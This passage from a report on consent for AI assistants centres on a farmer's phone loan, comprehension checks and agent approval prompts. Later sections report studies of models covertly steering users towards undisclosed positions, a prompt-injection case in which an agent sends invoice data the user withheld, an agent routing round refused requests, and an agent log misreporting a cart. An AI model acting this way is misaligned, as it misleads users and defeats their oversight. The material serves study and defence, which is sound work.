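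The views differ if she understands when the lender will take the money but doesn't realise that she will have none in her account then. On the standard view, she has not validly consented. Millum and Bromwich could say that she has, but that anyone with a duty of care towards her should not go ahead until she sees the problem.

A company might try to escape the duty to disclose by building an assistant that never reads the terms. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a researcher's failure to mention a risk does not invalidate consent if she didn't know about the risk, even if her ignorance was negligent and breached a professional duty to know her field. Dougherty's test handles this case better, because it covers whatever the person seeking consent could reasonably be expected to know. An assistant can read several screens of terms in seconds, so it is reasonable to expect it to read them.

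It should not then read them all aloud. US rules for research now require consent to begin with a short presentation of the key information. Millum and Bromwich say this should contain what a person must understand for her consent to be valid, and then what people like her would consider relevant. For the farmer, that suggests the following order:

1. Who receives what. The lender gets her contacts and payment records, and may take repayments from her account. This is what she is permitting.
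2. What she can lose. Repayments start a month after planting, before she has anything to sell, and the lender may call her relatives if she falls behind.
3. Whether she can undo it. Nobody can make the lender forget her contacts once it has them, so she should hear this before the assistant sends anything.
4. How to stop. She can refuse now, and she needs to know what happens to her phone account if she does. If she can cancel later, she needs to know how and until when.

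The assistant should tell the borrower the total she will repay when it explains what she can lose. Next, it should tell her the alternatives, including a smaller loan or none, and any commission the phone company earns. It can leave the details of the interest calculation until she asks. This order follows from the arguments about consent, and a product team would have to find out whether it helps borrowers understand more.

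### Choosing not to know

The farmer may not want to hear all this. A person can decline information and still give valid consent, which philosophers call a waiver, provided she knows what she is declining. Dougherty justifies waivers by the person's responsibility for her choice. If the other party has properly offered the facts and she chooses not to learn them, she cannot later complain that nobody told her. People waive information in this way whenever they accept terms of a reasonable length without reading them. The farmer did not waive the information in her loan terms, because she did not choose to be ignorant of several screens of text in a language she barely speaks.

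Dougherty also thinks people can take responsibility for some facts they tried and failed to grasp. One difficulty is that people cannot accept a risk they don't know exists. For example, a novice diver who doesn't know that pressure rises with depth cannot knowingly accept the dangers of pressure. Dougherty answers that people can know that something may go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be, without understanding the mechanism. But they cannot take responsibility for not knowing whether there are major risks, roughly how large those risks are, or what their alternatives are.

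This gives the assistant a usable rule. Once the farmer knows that the lender will judge her by her payment records, she can decline to hear more about the scoring. But she cannot waive being told that the repayments could empty her account, because until she is told, she does not know what she would be waiving.

Medical law recognises something similar. *Existential decision-making in a fatal progressive disease* reports that patients in Germany, Poland and Sweden may limit what their doctors tell them, and that doctors must record the request. *The Right to Know and the Right Not to Know Revisited* states that, in general, a waiver is valid only if it is free and informed, though it is unclear how strictly courts will apply this. Some scholars go further and defend a right not to know. *The Right Not to Know* reports that international bodies support this right, but that there is deep disagreement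 over whether it exists.

Lindberg (2026), in *Navigating patients’ refusal of information in clinical practice*, shows how hard a waiver can be to interpret. Her invented patient, Martha, is 76, has kidney failure and probably has less than a year to live. She tells her doctors that she wants to know nothing and that they should decide. She might mean it, or she might fear a painful death that they could prevent. Lindberg's main objection is that Martha cannot weigh the risk of not knowing something when she has no idea what it is. The doctors also cannot easily find out what her refusal covers, or whether it still stands, without raising the subject she wants to avoid.

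The assistant can partly meet this objection by naming the topic and the size of the risk, though even that might reveal to Martha what she is trying not to hear. The farmer's case is easier, since she is more likely to be impatient than frightened of the answer. If she says "just get me the loan", the assistant can give the main dangers in two sentences and ask whether she wants the rest. Her answer would apply only to this loan.

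### When nobody mentions the machine

A person can waive being told the details of a system only if she knows that the system exists. Brown and Yamoah describe diagnostic agents in Tanzania and Zambia. They call a system an autonomous diagnostic agent if it analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input at the time and produces a result for someone to act on, with no requirement that a human review it first.

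In Tanzania, health programmes use software called CAD4TB to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. An early study there found that it separated confirmed cases from healthy people fairly well (0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It appeals partly because it works where nobody is trained to read the images. Brown and Yamoah write that patients are not told that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask a person to check. If the software misses a case, the patient goes home untreated and may infect others. They find a similar gap in Zambia with software that screens for eye disease and tuberculosis.

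Their evidence about patients is thin. They collected no data from patients, and they acknowledge that the Zambian studies mostly do not address whether patients were informed. Someone in the clinic may have explained the software without recording it. The cases show only that these systems can operate without a guarantee that patients receive an explanation.

Whether this invalidates a patient's consent depends on how we describe what she agreed to. On Millum and Bromwich's minimal view, someone who agrees to an X-ray and a diagnosis may not need to understand who or what reads the image. But she might well expect the clinic to tell her that no person will look at the image, and if so, the clinic has a duty to do it. Brown and Yamoah regard the software's analysis as a medical act that requires separate consent. They propose telling patients, in plain words and their own language, that a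 computer analysed their data and that they may ask for human review. They also want every system to provide a way to get that review, and explanations that suit the people receiving them.

The farmer knows she is talking to an assistant, but she may not know the lender's software will also score her, perhaps with no person involved. The assistant should tell her this when it says who receives her records.

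### When the explainer takes sides

An assistant that explains a choice can also push the user towards one answer. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) tested six language models on 220 questions with no agreed answer, covering public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model choose a side six times per question and treated its usual choice as its own position. In fresh conversations, they had it argue for a given side (advocacy), discuss the question with a user who leaned one way (a hypothetical), or advise a user who leaned one way and had to make the decision.

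Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's own side. Each question produced two scores, *a* when the prompt favoured the model's side and *b* when it favoured the other. The average, (*a* + *b*)/2, measures how far the model favours its own side. Half the difference, (*a* − *b*)/2, measures how far it follows the user. For example, a model that scores +3 and −1 gets 1 on the first measure and 2 on the second.

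When asked to argue a side, all six models did so at almost full strength. They followed the request at 3.87 out of 4, with almost no trace of their own position. In the hypothetical conversations, they one-sidedly criticised the user's position in 46 percent of replies when it conflicted with their own, and in 16 percent when it agreed. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model did not say that it had a view. The rates varied a great deal:

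| Model | Replies one-sidedly critical of the user's position | Critical replies that disclosed the model's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 42% |
| Grok 4.6 | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19% | 0% |
| Ministral 14B | 13% | 6% |

When the user had a real decision to make, the models followed the user's leaning less than they did in hypothetical cases, but favored their own positions about as strongly. They disclosed a view in 15 percent of these replies, up from 8 percent in the hypothetical ones. They favored their own side more than four times as strongly on moral questions as on public policy.

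A model that gives neutral answers may still have a position. Sonnet and Muse both declined to reach a verdict in about 88 percent of their replies on policy. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of those questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent. Three models had openly available weights, so the researchers could also examine their internal activity. Ministral almost always followed the user on policy, yet a simple classifier trained on its internal activity identified with 88 percent accuracy which side it would have chosen, against a baseline of 53 percent. Altering this signal changed the advice, moving Qwen's average score in the hypothetical conversations from +1.29 to −1.76.

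The study does not show that an assistant would steer a farmer towards a particular loan. The questions had no right answers, every user began by saying which way they leaned, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. They used only English and one prompt template for each situation, and had no human ratings to check the scoring models against. But the seed loan also involves judgement, such as whether an early harvest is likely enough to justify the risk. An assistant could describe one lender's strengths and another's weaknesses without saying anything false, and the farmer would have trouble noticing the slant.

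Millum and Bromwich would object if someone used a one-sided account to control the farmer's decision. Their theory applies less well to a bias that nobody intended. Dougherty points out that a professor who carelessly writes a misleading course description does not control the students who sign up, but still owes them a better description. The phone company likewise owes the farmer a fair account of the loan, even if it never meant its assistant to favour a lender.

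The assistant should therefore say which option it favours and why, and give the best reason against it. This would let the farmer question the advice, but might not reduce its influence much. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warnings that an AI system was sycophantic (too ready to agree with its users) changed what people thought of it without reliably reducing its effect on them. Berzuk and colleagues similarly worry that people may be unable to resist social robots even when they know how the robots work. People respond more strongly to a physical robot than to a character on a screen, so the effect may be weaker for a voice on a phone. If the phone company earns a commission on the loan, the assistant must tell the farmer, but she may follow the recommendation anyway.

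## Comprehension checks and whether they work

Even when an assistant describes a loan fairly, it can't tell from the borrower's "yes" how much she understood. A comprehension check tests her understanding before the assistant accepts her consent. Researchers have used such checks for decades, often in HIV trials in poorer countries, so there is evidence on which questions to ask, how much a better explanation helps and what happens to people who fail.

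### How a check works

The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the facts the person must understand.
2. Explain them in her language.
3. Ask her about them.
4. Score her answers against a pass mark set in advance.
5. Explain again whatever she missed.
6. Retest her.
7. Accept her consent if she passes, and otherwise decline it.

Much of the ethical judgement goes into the first step. The HIV Prevention Trials Network (HPTN, 2006) wrote a checklist for a trial of two gels meant to prevent HIV. It pairs open questions with the points each answer must contain, so staff knew in advance what counted as a right answer. A woman had to know, among other things, that the study might not prove the gels worked, that she must not get pregnant for 30 months, and that refusing would not affect her access to care.

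Teach-back is the conversational form of the check. The systematic review *Teach-back* defines it as a process in which an educator explains something, the listener explains it back or demonstrates it, and the educator clears up any misunderstanding and checks again. It requires no reading, so it suits the farmer. Doctors don't use it much, though. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17 percent of trainee doctors in internal medicine said they routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

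Some tests measure capacity as well as knowledge. The UBACC is a brief questionnaire that screens people for trouble deciding about research, and the MacCAT-CR is a longer interview covering the four abilities that make up capacity. *Processes of consent in research for adults with impaired mental capacity* describes trials in which outpatients with schizophrenia scored better on both tests after a multimedia explanation, while healthy people scored much the same either way. It adds that simply correcting people's mistakes can also improve comprehension, so the multimedia may not be worth the cost. If scores depend on the explanation, a low score may reflect a bad explanation rather than a lack of capacity. The assistant should therefore explain the loan properly before anyone questions the farmer's capacity.

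### Closed questions overstate understanding

In a South African study published in 2006, Lindegger and colleagues measured the understanding of 59 people in four ways. Most were potential volunteers for HIV vaccine trials, and 92 percent had finished high school. aidsmap's *HIV vaccine trials* gives the share whose understanding counted as "good enough" by each method:

| Method | What the participant did | Good enough |
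|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Rated their own understanding | 86% |
| Checklist | Judged three statements on each topic true or false | 82% |
| Narrative | Explained the trial as if to a friend | 69% |
| Vignette | Said what should happen to an invented participant | 67% |

The checklist missed some dangerous errors. One participant passed the part about placebos but later said that the placebo and the vaccine both protect people. Another passed the part about false positives (an HIV vaccine can make an uninfected person test positive), then said that such a result meant the woman "was not faithful".

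MacQueen, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, found a larger gap in Tanzania. They read 80 women a consent form for an imaginary trial of an HIV prevention pill, then randomly gave half true-or-false questions and half open-ended questions covering the same 39 points. The true-or-false group averaged 32.4 points and the open-ended group 23.8.

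Guessing could explain most of this. Someone who knows *k* of the 39 points and guesses the rest at random will score *k* + (39 − *k*)/2 on average. For a score of 32.4, *k* is 25.8, which is close to the result from the open questions. People don't guess at random, so this is only a rough correction.

Open questions can also underestimate what people know. The Tanzanian women did worst when asked about the study's benefits, where they had to recall eight separate points in response to one question and a few prompts. MacQueen and colleagues suggest that some may also have held back because of cultural or gender norms. A shy farmer might also understand the debits but say little about them to the assistant on her phone.

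Mbogua, Mebrahtu and colleagues (2012), in *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment*, describe a sensible compromise that uses true-or-false questions for simple ideas and open scenarios for complex ones. An assistant could confirm the lender's name with a closed question, but should ask the farmer to explain in her own words what happens if she cannot pay.

Asking "Do you understand?" is a weaker check than either format. Women in both of MacQueen and colleagues' groups rated the material as easier than their scores suggested, and *Understanding Informed Consent*, a 2026 study from Romania, also found a mismatch. An approval prompt that accepts a bare "yes" tests understanding even less than that question does.

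### Three field studies

In Haiti, Daniel Fitzgerald and colleagues let people join a study of HIV transmission only if they got at least 12 of 15 questions right in an oral exam. Of the first 15 volunteers, who had a single meeting with a physician, three passed. Of the next 30, who had three meetings with a counsellor, 24 passed. The counsellor was a Haitian social worker who used visual props, according to Mantell's report on the study for the news site SciDev.Net.

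The improvement from 20 to 80 percent is too large to be due to chance. But the researchers did not assign people at random, and they changed the explainer, the number of meetings and the materials together, so we can't tell which change helped. Still, most of the early failures were probably due to poor explanation, since similar people passed when staff made more effort.

A later HIV study in Port-au-Prince let volunteers who failed its comprehension test try again. Staff showed 250 volunteers a video in small groups, and a social worker then met each of them alone. On the first test, 186 passed and 64 failed. Of those who failed, 47 came back for another round of explanation and 39 of them passed, which brought the total to 225, or 90 percent. Eight failed again, and 17 never came back. An assistant that can retest someone in the same conversation might lose fewer people.

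*A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* (Afolabi, McGrath and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised comparison with 311 adults eligible for a malaria trial, more than three quarters of whom had no formal education. Half watched a 19-minute video in Mandinka, Fula or Wolof, with acted scenes and with animations of side effects. The rest got the standard procedure, in which trained field staff interpreted an English information sheet aloud. Participants then answered 26 questions, nine of them open. The median score was 64 percent with the video and 40 percent without, and the video group continued to score higher during the four weeks of follow-up.

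Formal education made no significant difference to scores after Afolabi and colleagues adjusted for other factors, although women scored lower than men. In group discussions, most people in the standard group felt strongly that leaving the trial early was morally wrong, while most who had seen the video said they were free to leave. One participant who liked the pictures still preferred talking face to face, because it was easier to ask questions. Unlike a recording, a voice assistant can answer questions, but only if the user is paying attention and the assistant has the answer.

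Some of the video's advantage may come from replacing improvised interpretation with a carefully prepared translation. The typical viewer still got about a third of the questions wrong.

The results from Pemba, an island in Tanzania, were less encouraging. In *Informed consent procedure in a double blind randomized anthelminthic trial*, Palmeirim, Ross and colleagues (2020) questioned 254 caregivers of children invited to join a trial of a hookworm drug. The caregivers had received a pamphlet, attended an information session, done both or done neither. The pamphlet did not significantly improve answers to any of the 17 questions, while the session improved answers to seven, mostly about hookworm and the study procedures. Of the caregivers who had neither, 46 percent knew what hookworm was, compared with 86 percent of those who had attended a session.

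Yet only about a third of the people who attended a session knew they could withdraw their child without consequences, and about a third knew the drug could have mild side effects. On both points they did no better than people who had heard nothing. Participants need these facts to protect themselves, just as the borrower needs to know how to get out of the loan and what she could lose.

The comparison has two flaws. Caregivers who arrived early answered questions before the session and latecomers answered them afterwards, so the groups may have differed from the start. If the early arrivals were keener, the study underestimates the session's benefit. People may also have talked to each other between sessions. The low scores on withdrawal and side effects are just as worrying despite these flaws.

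### What the reviews add

In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve consent. The categories that did best, longer discussions and tests with feedback, were also those with the fewest studies. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, updated their work with 54 interventions, all from randomised trials:

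| Intervention | Number tested | Significantly improved understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Extended discussion | 6 | 50% |
| Improved consent form | 22 | 41% |
| Test with feedback | 3 | 33% |
| Multimedia | 16 | 31% |
| Other | 7 | 29% |

Nishimura and colleagues also pooled some of the trials, measuring effects in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. Improved forms raised understanding by an average of 1.73 standard deviations, but most of that came from simulated studies, where nobody was joining a real trial. In the three studies that weren't simulated, the effect was 0.57, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Extended discussion also had a significant benefit, though the paper gives its size as 0.53 in one place and 1.03 in another.

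The table may understate how well tests with feedback work. In a 1983 trial by Taub and colleagues, older volunteers who could repeat a quiz up to three times scored 89 percent, against 69 percent for the comparison group. Eyler and colleagues tried two versions with psychiatric patients in 2004 and saw gains of 10 and 11 points, but with only 32 and 24 people, neither gain was statistically significant. However, repeating the same quiz may partly teach people the answers to that quiz, which is a reason to change the wording of a retest.

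*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (2020), a review of consent to medical procedures, is more favourable. It concludes that interactive methods appear to work best, especially those with a test or teach-back. But nearly half of its 52 studies had a high risk of bias, and the studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. Nishimura and colleagues warn that their own findings may not apply to people who cannot read. For someone like the farmer, the Gambian and Haitian studies are probably a better guide than either review.

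### Pass marks and people who fail

Trials set very different pass marks. In *Optimizing the HIV/AIDS informed consent process in India*, women needed six correct answers out of eight to pass (75 percent, though the paper reports it as 80). A Kenyan study, *Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*, required eight out of ten and allowed two attempts. *Lessons learnt from the first controlled human malaria infection study*, in which volunteers in Nairobi were deliberately infected with malaria, required every answer to be right within three attempts. All 146 volunteers needed at least two attempts and 55 percent needed three, even though the team had explained the study at medical schools to people who already knew what research was.

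A pass mark of eight out of ten is less demanding than it sounds if the questions are true or false. Someone who knows six of the answers and guesses the other four has a 69 percent chance of getting at least the two more she needs. If she can retake the test with fresh guesses, her chance of passing rises to 90 percent.

A total score also gives every fact equal weight. The farmer could answer eight of ten questions correctly and still miss both the date of the first debit and the lender's right to call her relatives. It would be better to test only a short list of facts that she must get right. MacQueen and colleagues, whose open-ended questions produced an average score of 61 percent, ask whether that is good enough for a woman to enrol but don't answer. There may be no general answer, because it depends on which facts she missed.

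Turning away people who keep failing a comprehension check harms them more in some settings than in others. Someone turned away from an early safety trial loses little, because she would mostly have been taking a risk for the benefit of others. A farmer who cannot get a loan before the rains may lose a growing season. In the Port-au-Prince study, people with more schooling were more likely to pass the first test, so a strict rule would most often exclude those with the least education, who may also have the fewest other ways to borrow.

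If a borrower fails a comprehension check, the assistant should first try a different explanation, using an example instead of a definition or having a person explain the loan instead of the phone. If she still misunderstands something, the assistant should consider whether it matters to her decision. A borrower who knows the total she will repay has what she needs, even if she cannot explain how interest accumulates. But if she still thinks repayments start after harvest when they start earlier, the assistant should hold the application and look for a loan whose repayments do start after harvest. If one exists, it would solve her problem better than another explanation.

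A high failure rate can also be a sign of a poor explanation. If most borrowers miss the same question, the company should rewrite the explanation, or ask the lender to change the term, before drawing conclusions about its customers.

### What a pass leaves open

Passing a check shows that someone could give the right answers on one day. She may still not feel free to refuse, like the South African women who thought the hospital would not let them quit. She may also misunderstand facts that the check did not cover. Some of the Tanzanian women whom Iseselo and Tarimo interviewed knew what the vaccine project was for but not how long they had agreed to stay in it, and one expected to continue until a vaccine became available. The farmer could likewise misunderstand how long the lender will have access to her account.

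Understanding also fades. Afolabi and colleagues estimated that a typical participant's score would fall below half its starting level after 67 days with the video and 41 days without it. *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants* (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011) describes a quiz repeated every six months during a tuberculosis trial in Botswana. For a loan, the obvious time for a reminder is a few days before the first debit, while the farmer can still move money or call the lender.

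Understanding also does not necessarily change what people decide. In MacQueen and colleagues' study, only seven of the 80 women said they would not join the imaginary trial, and their scores ranged from low to perfect. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and refusing an imaginary trial has no consequences. But a company should not expect a check to stop borrowers from taking bad loans, because some will understand the terms and accept them anyway.

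### When software does the explaining

In 2009, long before language models explained consent forms, Bickmore and colleagues compared an interactive computer character with a human explainer, using an invented study. A review by Nishimura and colleagues gives average scores of 42 percent with the computer and 39 percent with the human, not a significant difference. Both helped more than reading the form alone, but the review reports that benefit only for people with adequate health literacy. The sample was 18 people, so the study is weak evidence that a machine can match a person, and it reveals little about users who struggle to read.

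A language model can rewrite several screens of terms in short words almost instantly. That improves readability, which the standard formulas calculate mainly from word and sentence length, but people do not always understand a more readable text better. In 1998, Davis and colleagues shortened a consent form, added pictures and lowered its reading level from college to that of a twelve-year-old. Understanding went from 56 to 58 percent, not a significant change. Other simplified forms improved understanding much more, such as one that Murphy and colleagues illustrated for women at risk of HIV, where scores rose from 70 to 83 percent. Palmeirim and colleagues cite a 2015 trial by Paris and colleagues in which improved documents reduced enrolment without increasing patients' understanding.

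Being satisfied with a consent process is different from understanding what was agreed to. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, participants were overwhelmingly positive about how researchers had obtained their consent, while staff worried about how much participants had understood. People might well enjoy talking to a patient, fluent assistant and still not know when the debits begin. A company testing such an assistant should ask users open questions afterwards and compare their answers with those of people who heard a human explanation. It should also report readability and satisfaction, but neither can replace that comparison.

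### A check for the seed loan

The assistant might begin by saying something like this, in the farmer's own language:

"This lender will see the people saved in your phone and the money that goes in and out of your account. One month after you plant, it will start taking money from your account by itself. You will not have sold anything by then. If the money is not there, it may phone people you know. Once I send it your contacts, I cannot get them back. You can say no."

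It would then explain that it wants to make sure it has been clear, and ask:

| Question | What the answer must include | What to say if she misses it |
|---|---|---|
| "What will the lender see on your phone?" | Her contacts and her mobile-money records | "It will get your cousin's number, and everyone else's. It will also see who pays you and what you spend." |
| "When does it first take money, and who sends it?" | A month after planting; the lender takes it | "You do not send it. The lender takes it, one month after you plant." |
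| "Your neighbour has the same loan. It is a month after planting and her account is empty. What happens?" | She falls behind, and the lender may phone people she knows | "The lender looks for its money and finds none. Now she is late, so it may phone her family." |
| "If you change your mind after I send this, can you get your contacts back?" | No | "It is like telling someone a secret. You cannot make them forget it." |
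| "What happens if you say no now?" | The assistant sends nothing, and she can look for another loan | "I will not send anything. We can look for a different loan." |

She may understand what would happen to her neighbour without applying it to herself, so the assistant should also ask, "Where will your own money come from that month?" She may answer that her son sends wages home, which would make the loan less dangerous than it looked. If she says "from the harvest", she has missed the main problem.

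She must answer all five questions correctly, in any words. The assistant should explain only the ones she missed and then ask them in a new way, for example by making the neighbour a man who spent his savings on a funeral. MacQueen and colleagues point out that long explanations of things people already know are also a burden. If she still gets any wrong after a second retest, the assistant should stop asking and offer to save the application, find someone she can talk to, or look for another lender. These questions are a first draft, and a team would need to try them with farmers before relying on them.

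### Who marks the answers

If the assistant explains the loan and then marks the farmer's answers, it may not catch its own mistakes. Suppose it misreads the contract and tells her that the debits start after harvest. She repeats this, it marks her right, and the record wrongly shows that she understood the loan. The assistant may also mark too generously because it has a task to finish, or mistake a vague or poorly recorded answer for the one it expects.

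Human researchers face much the same problem, since the staff who explain a trial often test volunteers' understanding of it and want them to join. Asking explainers to judge themselves doesn't seem to help. In a trial by Lavori and colleagues with 836 participants, included in the review by Nishimura and colleagues, staff assessed their own performance after every consent discussion. Participants' understanding was 79 percent, compared with 78 percent without the self-assessment. In a trial by Stiles and colleagues, having a neutral facilitator sit in on the conversation did no better, so an independent observer who does not check the answers may add little.

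A safer design would take the answer key directly from the contract before the explanation begins. A separate system would mark the farmer's answers against that key without seeing what the assistant had told her, so that an error in the explanation would show up as a wrong answer. Two systems built on the same model might misread a clause in the same way, so ordinary software should compare dates and amounts with the figures the lender will use. When her answer is unclear, the marking system should ask again, because a needless question takes her half a minute and a false pass could cost her the money in her account.

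People who speak her language should also mark a random sample of recorded answers, with the borrowers' permission, and count how often the system passed someone it should not have. The phone company earns more when borrowers pass, so it would be better for a farmers' association or a regulator to choose the sample and publish the count.

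## Asking users to approve an agent's actions one by one

An assistant can reasonably spend a few minutes checking that a user understands a loan before applying for it, but it cannot do this before each of the dozen or so tool calls that the application takes. Most products instead stop the agent at certain steps and ask the user for permission. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, asks before it does anything with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

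### What a prompt shows

An approval prompt describes one tool call. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask only "Allow this action?", and most prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line. A command names an operation without describing its effects. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files, 105 involved the user's review as part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information.

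The user has to work out for herself what the command will do, which data it will use and where they came from, whether the task requires it, and whether anyone can undo it. A programmer can sometimes answer these questions by reading the script, but the farmer whose assistant asks aloud, "Shall I send the form?" has no file to open.

### A harmless step that completes a forbidden result

Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the information the user needs to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to an external auditor. During the task, the agent reads a vendor's note in which someone has planted instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called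 report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user can check everything in this request and find nothing wrong. She allowed the agent to send files, she approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. If she says yes, the auditor receives the data she wanted to hold back. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorisation failure, because an action that is acceptable by itself completes a workflow the user prohibited. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which a careful reader can spot in the request. Reading the auditor request carefully doesn't reveal the problem, because the relevant fact lies several steps earlier.

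An agent could probably make the same mistake without an attacker. Suppose the farmer has told her assistant that nobody should bother her family. It asks to read her contacts, and she agrees because it asks whenever she makes a call. It then attaches the contact list to the loan application and asks whether to send the form. Neither question mentions her family, but if she says yes to the second, the lender gets her relatives' numbers.

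### Warnings that people stop reading

Phone apps raised a simpler version of this problem. In 2011, Android showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app, and they could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 more in person. In both groups, 17 percent looked at the permissions when installing an app. Of the 24 in-person participants whose attention the researchers could classify, ten did not know the list existed.

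Only 3 percent of survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. The scoring was strict, and just over half of the answers included at least one correct choice. But people often misjudged how much a permission allowed. Of those asked about the permission to read contact data, 60 percent knew that the app could read their contacts, but only 22 percent knew that it could also read their call history. The permission to make phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". While 35 percent of people knew that it allowed calls, 32 percent thought it allowed charges to their credit card.

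Three of the people who ignored the list said that they used to read it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspect warning fatigue, since about 90 percent of apps displayed such warnings. People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing and seldom matters, which psychologists call habituation. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed different versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made people less likely to accept. They conclude that people have grown used to dialogs that block their way, presumably because of software licence agreements, and accept them blindly. A loan prompt that looks or sounds like ordinary terms and conditions may therefore get an automatic "yes".

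Agents ask for permission far more often than app stores did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

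Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most prompts with automated review. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and people protecting their own work might well do better. The decline during a session looks like habituation, but it could also appear if hastier testers reached more prompts. People outside the software industry also make mistakes about everyday actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), those who were asked about every action approved 40.3 percent of the actions that went beyond the assigned task.

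Current products offer few good alternatives to approving each action. Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could not inspect and had little control over. Some products also let users set rules in advance, but these help only if users choose rules that determine whether an action is allowed.

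### What experts see and miss

Approval prompts seem to be hard even for people with technical knowledge. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, all of whom use agents. In the survey, 73 percent said they fully understood how their agents behave, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Practitioners judge an agent by its changes, logs and results, and 63 percent of those surveyed doubted that agents take the actions they claim to.

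Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so people may be less careful in practice.

Many practitioners rely on cues to decide whether to approve a request. About a third check which file it names, and a quarter check the command or title. Neither check would have helped with report.csv. Ninety-eight percent were more willing to allow read-only access, which makes sense if the worry is damage to files. But the auditor leak began with reading data, and so would the leak of the farmer's contacts. The practitioners did see this danger when a request was plainly about private data, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

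Refusing an action can also go wrong. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. A user could then say "do nothing that needs my password" rather than just "do not read my password file". Similarly, if the farmer refuses access to her contacts, the assistant should not look for her relatives' numbers in her call history.

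*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them. Thirty-six people who knew Python each completed six tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. Beginners fixed it 17 percent of the time, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Skill seems to have helped, but experience with agents did not.

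Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught a defect. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79 percent of cases. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect. An obvious failure may briefly make people more alert. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. All of them were reviewing finished code that they could run and edit, while someone answering a one-line prompt has fewer ways to check what they are approving.

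Showing the agent's steps more clearly may not help users judge its work more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people in the final study found errors faster with it, but their answers were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but its results are consistent with a comparison of oversight strategies cited in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). In that comparison, the choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than whether they could correct them.

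The agent's own account can also be wrong. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

### Showing the consequence

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising an agent's actions around the user's "mandate", meaning her expectations of how it should carry out the task, instead of listing them in the order they happened. Hossain and colleagues built and tested an approval screen on a similar idea, which they call the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four design principles:

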